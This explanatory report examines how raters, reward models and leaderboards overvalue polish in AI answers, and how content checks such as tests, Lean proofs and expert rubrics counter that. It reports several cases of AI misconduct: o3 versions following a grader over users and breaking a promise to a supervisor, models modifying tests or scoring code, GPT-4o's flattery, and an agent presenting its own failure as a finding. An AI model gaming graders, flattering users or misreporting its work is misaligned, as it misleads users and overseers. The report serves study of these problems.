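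People were also better at describing their preferences when they commented on particular answers. An automatic search of written feedback, which missed many requests, found that at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in their other conversations. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would probably learn more by asking people about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

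The answers in PRISM had a median length of only 57 words, so an extra sentence could easily add something useful. The results may not apply to the much longer answers that current models often write, and they may understate how much formatting influences other ratings. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for analysing such data, differences in structured formatting are relevant to about 20% of comparisons in PRISM but 71% in data from public sites where users compare chatbots.

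#### Do raters know why they chose an answer?

If developers ask raters to explain their choices, the explanations may be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of these 200 swaps.

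One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But some people based their justifications on the answer they had chosen, and about 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

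Participants who missed the swap may still have had reasons for their original choice. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, and may have trusted the page more than their memory. But if people can give reasons for a choice they did not make, a sensible explanation is weak evidence of what caused the choice. A better test is to change one feature of an answer and see whether ratings change.

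### Lack of knowledge, lack of time and taste

Raters may reward a polished wrong answer because they don't know enough to find the mistake, because they lack the time or sources to look for it, or because they like polish enough to accept a mistake. More time would help only if they could use it to check the answer, and neither time nor expertise would change a rater's taste for polish.

Taste probably doesn't explain the errors that Wen and colleagues measured, because they asked people only about correctness and paid more for correct judgments. It probably doesn't explain the factual errors that crowdworkers missed in Hosking and colleagues' experiment either, since they were asked whether the answer was wrong, not whether they liked it. In PRISM and the comparisons with ChatGPT, people gave overall judgments, so taste could have played a part.

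Lack of time probably explains much of the difficulty with the story questions. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, which suggests that ordinary readers can usually find the answer if they can read the whole story. The cause is less clear for the programmers. They spent just over nine of their ten minutes on an average program, and more time might have helped them write better tests. But they may also have lacked the skill to think of cases where the program would fail.

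Experts seem to approach the task differently. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how specialists assessed AI answers to questions about scientific papers. They deliberately tested the systems, for example by checking whether an answer had used the right section of a paper. Most preferred a system that admitted it lacked information to one that gave an unreliable answer.

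PRISM participants gave lower ratings to refusals and statements about being an AI, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated cautious answers lowest for quality. The contrast may reflect expertise, but the tasks also differed, since admitting that a paper does not contain the answer is more useful than refusing a reasonable request. Expertise also does not guarantee that people will check, as shown by the experienced radiologists who followed incorrect AI advice.

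None of these studies varied expertise, time and access to sources separately, and Wen and colleagues name the lack of variation in raters' ability as a limitation of theirs. An experiment could do this by asking people to choose between a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one under different conditions. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Raters and conditions | Share choosing the polished wrong answer |
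|---|---|
| Non-experts with three minutes and no sources | 60% |
| Non-experts with an hour and sources | 40% |
| Experts with an hour and sources | 15% |
| Experts who know which answer is wrong | 5% |

In this example, time and sources would reduce the share of raters who choose the polished wrong answer by 20 percentage points, and expertise would reduce it by another 25. Experts would still miss some mistakes, which accounts for 10 points, and 5% would choose the polished answer even though they knew it was wrong. The experiment should also include experts with only three minutes, because expertise may matter more or less when people are in a hurry. If half of the raters still chose the wrong answer after learning that it was wrong, helping them check would not solve the problem, and the developer would have to ask about correctness separately instead of relying on their overall preference.

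### When polish is part of quality

A preference for polish is sometimes reasonable. Readers can find what they need faster in a well-organised answer, and a longer answer may explain something that a shorter one leaves out. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive, as one would expect if raters want more information but dislike padding. People also have good reason to mark down a refusal that leaves them without an answer.

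Clear structure can make mistakes easier to find. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the original model tended to split its code into separate functions, and raters could sometimes see which one contained the error. After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer such functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. These programs misled people partly because they were harder to read. A limit on program length may have encouraged this dense style, as Chandna and colleagues suggest, but the effect on raters still shows that readability can help people find errors.

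A preference for a confident tone is harder to defend. Confidence would be informative if models sounded sure only when they were likely to be right, but Hosking and colleagues made models sound confident by telling them to, and the confident answers contained no fewer errors. Lists, length and tone therefore need separate tests, even though they often appear together.

A good test would keep the facts the same and change only the presentation. Some participants would rate the answers, while others would use them for a task, such as solving a problem or finding a planted mistake. If people do better with a structured answer than with a plain one, raters are right to prefer it. If the structured answer gets higher ratings but people do no better with it, the preference is either a bias or a matter of taste. To tell which, researchers could ask whether people still prefer the structured answer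 after learning that it doesn't help them.

Testing whether raters reward length or the information that comes with it requires two longer versions of an answer, one with relevant information added and one with only padding. If raters reward both equally, they are responding to length. If they reward only the informative version, length is a reasonable guide to quality as long as models don't pad their answers. The PRISM data can't separate these cases, because longer answers may also have contained more information. Hosking and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation, because the instruction to be cautious changed what the models claimed as well as how they sounded.

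Researchers can also measure what raters notice separately from what they like. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) does this for 90 AI-written replies to people seeking emotional support. Members of the public marked whether each reply showed particular behaviours and rated how helpful and desirable it was. For a subset of the replies, the researchers compared the public's marks with those of two experts, to see how often the public noticed the behaviours the experts found and how often they agreed that a behaviour was absent. Someone who notices a harmful behaviour and still likes the reply has a different preference from the experts, while someone who misses it may only need help to see it. This comparison assumes the experts are right about which behaviours are harmful, which researchers could test by following up with the people who received the replies.

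## How training and leaderboards enlarge raters' errors

A rater with a mild preference for polish will often still choose the better of two answers. But developers use ratings to train models and choose between versions, so the same preference affects a very large number of choices. Models' answers can then become much more polished while improving far less in quality.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

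Suppose a model's answers to a question vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 and in polish with a standard deviation of 3. Both follow a normal distribution, and they are unrelated. A judge scores each answer as

score = quality + 0.5 × polish

A unit of polish counts half as much as a unit of quality. If two equally good answers differ by one unit of polish, a rater has a 62% chance of picking the more polished one under the reward-model formula, which is a fairly mild preference.

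Polish still accounts for most of the variance in the score, because answers differ much more in polish than in quality. The total variance is 1² + (0.5 × 3)² = 3.25, and polish contributes 2.25 of this, or 69%.

Now the model writes 16 answers and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in quality or polish is 1.77 times that trait's covariance with the score, divided by the score's standard deviation (√3.25, or 1.80). The covariance is 1 for quality and 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 for polish.

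| Answers to choose from | Quality gain if the judge scores quality alone | Quality gain with this score | Polish gain with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.98 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.80 | 8.1 |

When choosing from 16 answers, the judge gets a little over half of the possible improvement in quality and a much larger increase in polish. The judge needs nearly 1,000 answers to match the improvement in quality that a judge of quality alone gets from 16.

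Quality still rises in this example because polished answers are no worse than others on average. It can fall if polished answers tend to be worse, for instance because a confident tone leaves no room for necessary caveats. If *c* is the covariance between quality and polish, the covariance between quality and the score is 1 + 0.5*c*. Selection lowers quality when this is negative, which here requires a correlation between quality and polish below about −0.67. At a correlation of −0.8, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers lowers quality by 0.38 and raises polish by 4.0.

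Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by *β*, for moving away from the original model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(score/*β*). In the example, this raises average quality by 1/*β* and average polish by 4.5/*β*, the same ratio as before.

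### What reward models learned to reward

Length is the best-studied case. A 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues found that much of the measured gain from training on preferences was due to longer answers, according to the summary in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026).

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, lists, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, the researchers had a language model write 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. One pair might contain a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise and a much wordier one making similar points. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the preferences of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

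The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The general-purpose models chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Some disagreement is inevitable, since a fourth person would not always agree with the majority of three either.

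The reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. A developer who thinks models use too many lists therefore can't attribute that to a mismatch between the reward models and people's preferences.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have amplified such small imbalances. Across the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

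This comparison probably exaggerates how much the reward models added, because the jargon and padding in the test pairs served no purpose. In ordinary answers, technical terms may accompany real expertise, so the reward models may have learned an association that usually holds and applied it where it didn't. Similarly, long words went with better grades among students but hurt the essays Oppenheimer inserted them into.

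Using a general-purpose model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that such judges' scores depend more on style than on factual accuracy and safety.

#### A phrase that spreads

Some habits do little harm in one answer but irritate readers when they are everywhere. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the frequency of "rather than" in computational linguistics papers rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, and it was higher still in papers that they had GPT models write. Two of the researchers labelled examples without knowing their source, and found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying but about one in ten of those from 2026.

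People who rated answers for public training datasets favoured the phrase, and publicly available reward models also scored it higher. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that training on pairwise choices caused the increase. A rater who sees one answer may appreciate a sentence that makes clear what the writer does not mean, but can't tell how tiresome the habit becomes over a whole paper. This explanation is a conjecture because companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training data.

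### Models that follow their grader

In the best-of-16 example, polished answers become more common even though the model has no information about the judge. A capable model may also learn to infer what its grader rewards and produce it. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves just like one that follows its developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate a model's tendency to follow a grader's preferences from its tendency to follow users' preferences. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. The first copy's documents said that an automated grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences.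 If 80% of the first copy's programs use the style and only 30% of the second's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers used training documents because models often recognise a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a test.

They applied this method to four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that did not include safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more, whether these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional EU law. When two of those other three conflicted with each other, how much the models favored one over the other changed comparatively little.

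In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
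| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on the documents, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. But documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it behave much better. Its good behaviour depended largely on what it had learned about the grader.

The method also gave mostly sensible results on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, although a model trained to please users still followed the grader slightly more on three of four tests. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the trend in o3 was clear on two of the four main coding tests but weaker and mixed on the others.

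This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. It is only indirect evidence about polish, because the documents involved automated grading of code, not a reward model trained on raters' choices. But a model with this tendency could learn to add polish wherever it predicted that the grader would reward it. High scores from that grader would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

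### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In the best-of-16 example, raising the weight on polish from 0.5 to 1 would similarly cut the gain in quality from 0.98 to 0.56.

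Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and tried the model with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the model because of the positive user data. That data was a poor check for flattery because, if users' approval during training had made the model more flattering, users in a trial were likely to favour the flattering version too.

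The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

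OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up data. Still, the explanation is a rare account from a developer of how a reward that looked useful by itself may have contributed to a worse model.

### Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

Leaderboards can create a similar incentive. The best-known one, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), is based on public votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then votes for one, calls it a tie, or says both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

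On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. The version people could download was different. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, changed their rules and added the downloadable version.

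The Decoder found that the experimental version's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Neowin reports that the downloadable version later ranked below months-old competitors, and that a Meta executive denied manipulating the results. The rules did not specifically forbid customised entries, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

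A developer can also raise its leaderboard score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. To show how much luck matters, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

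The identical copies' scores had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, chance alone would put the best of 27 identical models about 21 points above its true score. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 21-point lead wins about 53% of votes against its opponent, so chance alone would make only a modest difference. The gain is larger if the versions really differ. Its size in practice is unclear because Singh and colleagues give conflicting results for their own simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

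They also found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test of similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

### Adjusting votes for style

Before Llama 4, Arena's operators had already tried to reduce the advantage of polish through style control. This statistical correction estimates how strong a model would appear if its answers matched its opponent's in length and amount of formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method.

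Without style control, each model has a single strength, *β*, and the probability that model A beats model B is *σ*(*β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub>), the same formula that reward models use for two answers. Style control adds a term for each measured feature of the two answers:

P(A wins) = *σ*(*β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub> + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sub>3</sub>*z*<sub>3</sub> + *γ*<sub>4</sub>*z*<sub>4</sub>)

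The four *z* values compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each is the difference between the answers divided by their sum, then put on a common scale. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore count as much further apart in length than answers of 500 and 520. A logistic regression on all the votes finds the values of *β* and *γ* that best predict which answer won. It can separate them because the relative length of the same two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt.

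Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answers are longer by one standard deviation of *z* should win about 56% of the time. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B with answers that are longer by this amount and otherwise similar in style. After the adjustment, A's expected win rate falls to about 54%.

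The correction changed some models' positions considerably:

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Style control can also remove credit that a model deserves. If longer answers win because they explain more, the regression attributes part of that advantage to length. LMSYS acknowledges this and suggests randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

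The method also adjusts only for features that someone has chosen to measure. In 2025, Arena extended it to emojis and emotional tone, after finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 then dropped in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. These changes do not prove that voters were wrong, since a cheerful answer may also have been better.

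Style control is now common. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected automated judgments for answer length, which made it harder for developers to raise their scores with longer answers and brought the results closer to Arena's.

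### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers can correct the reward model as well as the leaderboard, for example by subtracting points for length. But the model being trained can still score higher through any other feature the reward model overvalues.

In the best-of-16 example, suppose polish consists of length and confidence, which are unrelated to each other and to quality. Each has a standard deviation of 3 and a weight of 0.5. The developer then removes length from the score.

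| Score | Quality gain | Length gain | Confidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality + 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence | 0.75 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Quality + 0.5 × confidence | 0.98 | 0 | 4.4 |

Correcting for length improves quality, but confidence rises by more than before because confidence now accounts for a larger part of the score. A developer who measured only length and quality would miss the rise in confidence. The result can be worse if longer answers contained useful information, or if confidence comes at the expense of accuracy.

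Lamparth and colleagues found a harmful case when they trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for every token. They tested three penalty sizes, including zero, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
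| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The model became more confident as its factual accuracy fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have seen shorter answers and no harm. Training without the length penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages cautious phrases and that reward models score their absence as confidence. But the shorter answers might also have left out useful information, and the experiment involved only one small model and one reward model.

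They thought flattery might increase too. In a separate analysis of 14,375 AI responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a preference for short answers could favour siding with the person. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on flattery.

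#### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. If its scores no longer rise with length, the correction appears to have worked. But training may lead the language model to write in ways that were rare or absent in that collection.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can always tell a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or does more harm than good, even if the developer knows each answer's true quality. They construct four starting models for which the test results are identical but training leads to different outcomes. A developer therefore has to use the corrected reward model to train a model, or at least to select its answers, and then measure the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and tracking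 length, confidence and flattery as well as quality.

None of the 30 published corrections reviewed came with all the evidence needed to confirm that it worked. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved it, but their papers did not report enough about side effects. The papers on the other 13 gave no measurements of how quality changed in the answers that the corrected reward led to.

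Style control on a leaderboard could redirect developers' efforts in a similar way, since a company that gains nothing from longer answers can still try a warmer tone. Correcting for more features helps only with those features. Zamaraeva and colleagues likewise expect that if developers penalised "rather than", models would make the same kind of contrast in other words.

### Why employers adapted and reward models do not

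Employers on Freelancer.com also faced a sudden increase in polish, and within months they roughly halved the weight they gave to tailoring when deciding whom to contact. If the judge in the best-of-16 example halved the weight on polish, from 0.5 to 0.25, the gain in quality would rise from 0.98 to 1.41.

A fixed reward model can't make this adjustment. Its score for a given answer stays the same however common the features it overvalues become. An employer who hires someone because of a good proposal can see how the job turns out and judge the next proposal differently, but a reward model's scoring doesn't change until a developer retrains it. A reward model is also easier to exploit than an employer. Freelancers have to guess what employers want, whereas the training algorithm receives the reward model's exact score for each answer and repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise its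 scores.

People who judge AI answers may adapt as employers did. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that Arena voters' standards have risen over time. But stricter voters may still give polish as much weight as before, and their new standards affect a reward model only if a developer trains it on new votes.

Retraining can partly correct a reward model's bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra examples in which the padded, vague or flattering answer was the wrong choice. This reduced the models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, without much change in their scores on a general test. Discounting such features can also penalise answers that deserve credit, such as an explanation that needs to be long, just as employers' wariness of tailored proposals can penalise deserving people. If new raters cannot tell a polished wrong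 answer from a right one, a reward model retrained on their ratings will have the same bias.

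## Judging AI work by checking its content

Developers can reduce this bias by scoring AI output in ways that depend less on how it looks. They can run the programs an AI writes, have a computer check its proofs, penalise wrong guesses, or give experts enough time to examine the work.

### Tests of what a program does

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Tidy code and confident comments don't help a program pass. But a test covers only the inputs someone thought to include. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 61% chance of passing 50 randomly chosen tests and a 5% chance of passing 300.

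During training, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to handle the tested cases and little else. It may also learn to cheat. The US standards agency NIST reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw models modify the tests or scoring code, or find the answer that evaluators were using to check their work. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many of the benchmarks.

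Evaluators can keep the tests where the model can't read or change them. That stops tampering, but a hidden set of tests can still be too small or miss the cases that matter.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A mathematical proof covers every case, so checking one by computer gives a much stronger guarantee than any number of tests. The most popular tool for this among mathematicians is Lean, which Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) describes as a programming language and a proof assistant. The user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this kind of checking as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on.

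AI has made that bottleneck much tighter. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

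Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean is good at catching mistakes like a sign error, because the faulty step would not pass its check. The three withdrawals don't show how many of the other unchecked papers contain errors, since some mistakes take experts much longer than a day to find.

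Lean code does not always prove what the paper claims, however. Xena, a blog about Lean, recommends first checking whether the theorem in the code matches the theorem in the paper. It gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The code lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

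Lean would reject any proof of that statement, so this mistake would be caught. Code that correctly proves a different theorem from the one in the paper is harder to notice. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. A reader who trusts a paper just because it comes with Lean code is still judging it by its polish.

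Checking the statement can be a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

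Somebody also has to run the code. The Xena author's computer ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

Reviewers have to look for shortcuts too. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a programmer can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will still accept everything built on that gap. The main files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no such gaps. Lean has also had a bug that affected its soundness, though Xena still considers a properly examined Lean proof important evidence.

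A check may cover only part of the work. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that share the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but have a different smooth structure. Any such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one such counterexample. OpenAI claims in the papers that there are infinitely many.

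Lean cannot judge whether a paper is important, readable or fair to earlier researchers. OpenAI said each of its August results had a Lean certificate, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), mathematicians nevertheless accused the company of research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

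### Penalising confident guesses

Most questions people ask AI models can't be settled by formal proof, but some have a known answer. Ordinary tests of such questions count only correct answers, so guessing can't lower a model's score. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, discourages guessing. Its main index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines to answer.

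If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so it should answer only when *p* is above 50%. With a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer, the threshold becomes *k*/(1 + *k*), so a penalty of 3 would make answering worthwhile only above 75%. An evaluator can choose the penalty to reflect how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

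These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly and has the highest of these rates, while another answers 50% correctly and has the lowest:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a 59% rate | 600 | 236 | 164 | 364 |
| Model with a 4% rate | 500 | 20 | 480 | 480 |

The first model answers more questions correctly, but the second scores higher because it rarely guesses. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. A model that got 95% of the questions right and guessed wrong on 59% of the rest would be wrong on only about 3% of all questions. A useless model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

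This kind of scoring counters the reward for sounding sure, but it requires questions with short, settled answers. Evaluators can't use it to check whether a 20-page report draws too strong a conclusion from its data.

### Blind comparison by experts

When work has no single right answer, developers can ask experts to compare an AI's product with a professional's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *GDPval*. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work. The tasks called for deliverables such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled deliverables by AI models and people.

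Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders judging 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the human's or better. It excelled at aesthetics such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and the other models most often lost because they didn't follow the instructions.

Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them for cut-off text, overlaps and other visual faults. This eliminated black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also told it to check its work for correctness, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

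Experts reward presentation too, but in this case they often had good reason, since a client can't use a slide with half its text missing. However, each comparison gives a single verdict, which doesn't separate errors that make a document unusable from a preference for a more attractive one. Asking graders about accuracy, usability and appearance separately would show how much each mattered.

A single verdict also doesn't show how bad a failure is. When other experts re-rated GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's version, unlike the original grader.

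Experts agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders who picked winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

OpenAI has since turned to other tests. It reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (October 2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, it cited Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Rojas reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

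Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced another professional benchmark in *GDPx*. It covers 11 fields in which they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12%. This is consistent with the much higher GDPval figures, because GDPval measures whether a model's work beats a professional's, while GDPx is deliberately difficult.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists what good work should do, and graders check the items one by one. This makes it harder for one impressive feature to influence the whole judgment, just as Dr. Fox's audiences gave more measured answers when researchers asked specifically about learning.

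Epoch AI used rubrics to test whether AI could do its staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. None of the work was good enough to accept without changes. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard for employees.

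A report can meet most of the criteria in a rubric and still contain a fatal mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted items and only one covers whether the main conclusion is right, a report with a false conclusion can still score 95%. Evaluators can prevent this by requiring reports to pass the essential items regardless of their total score.

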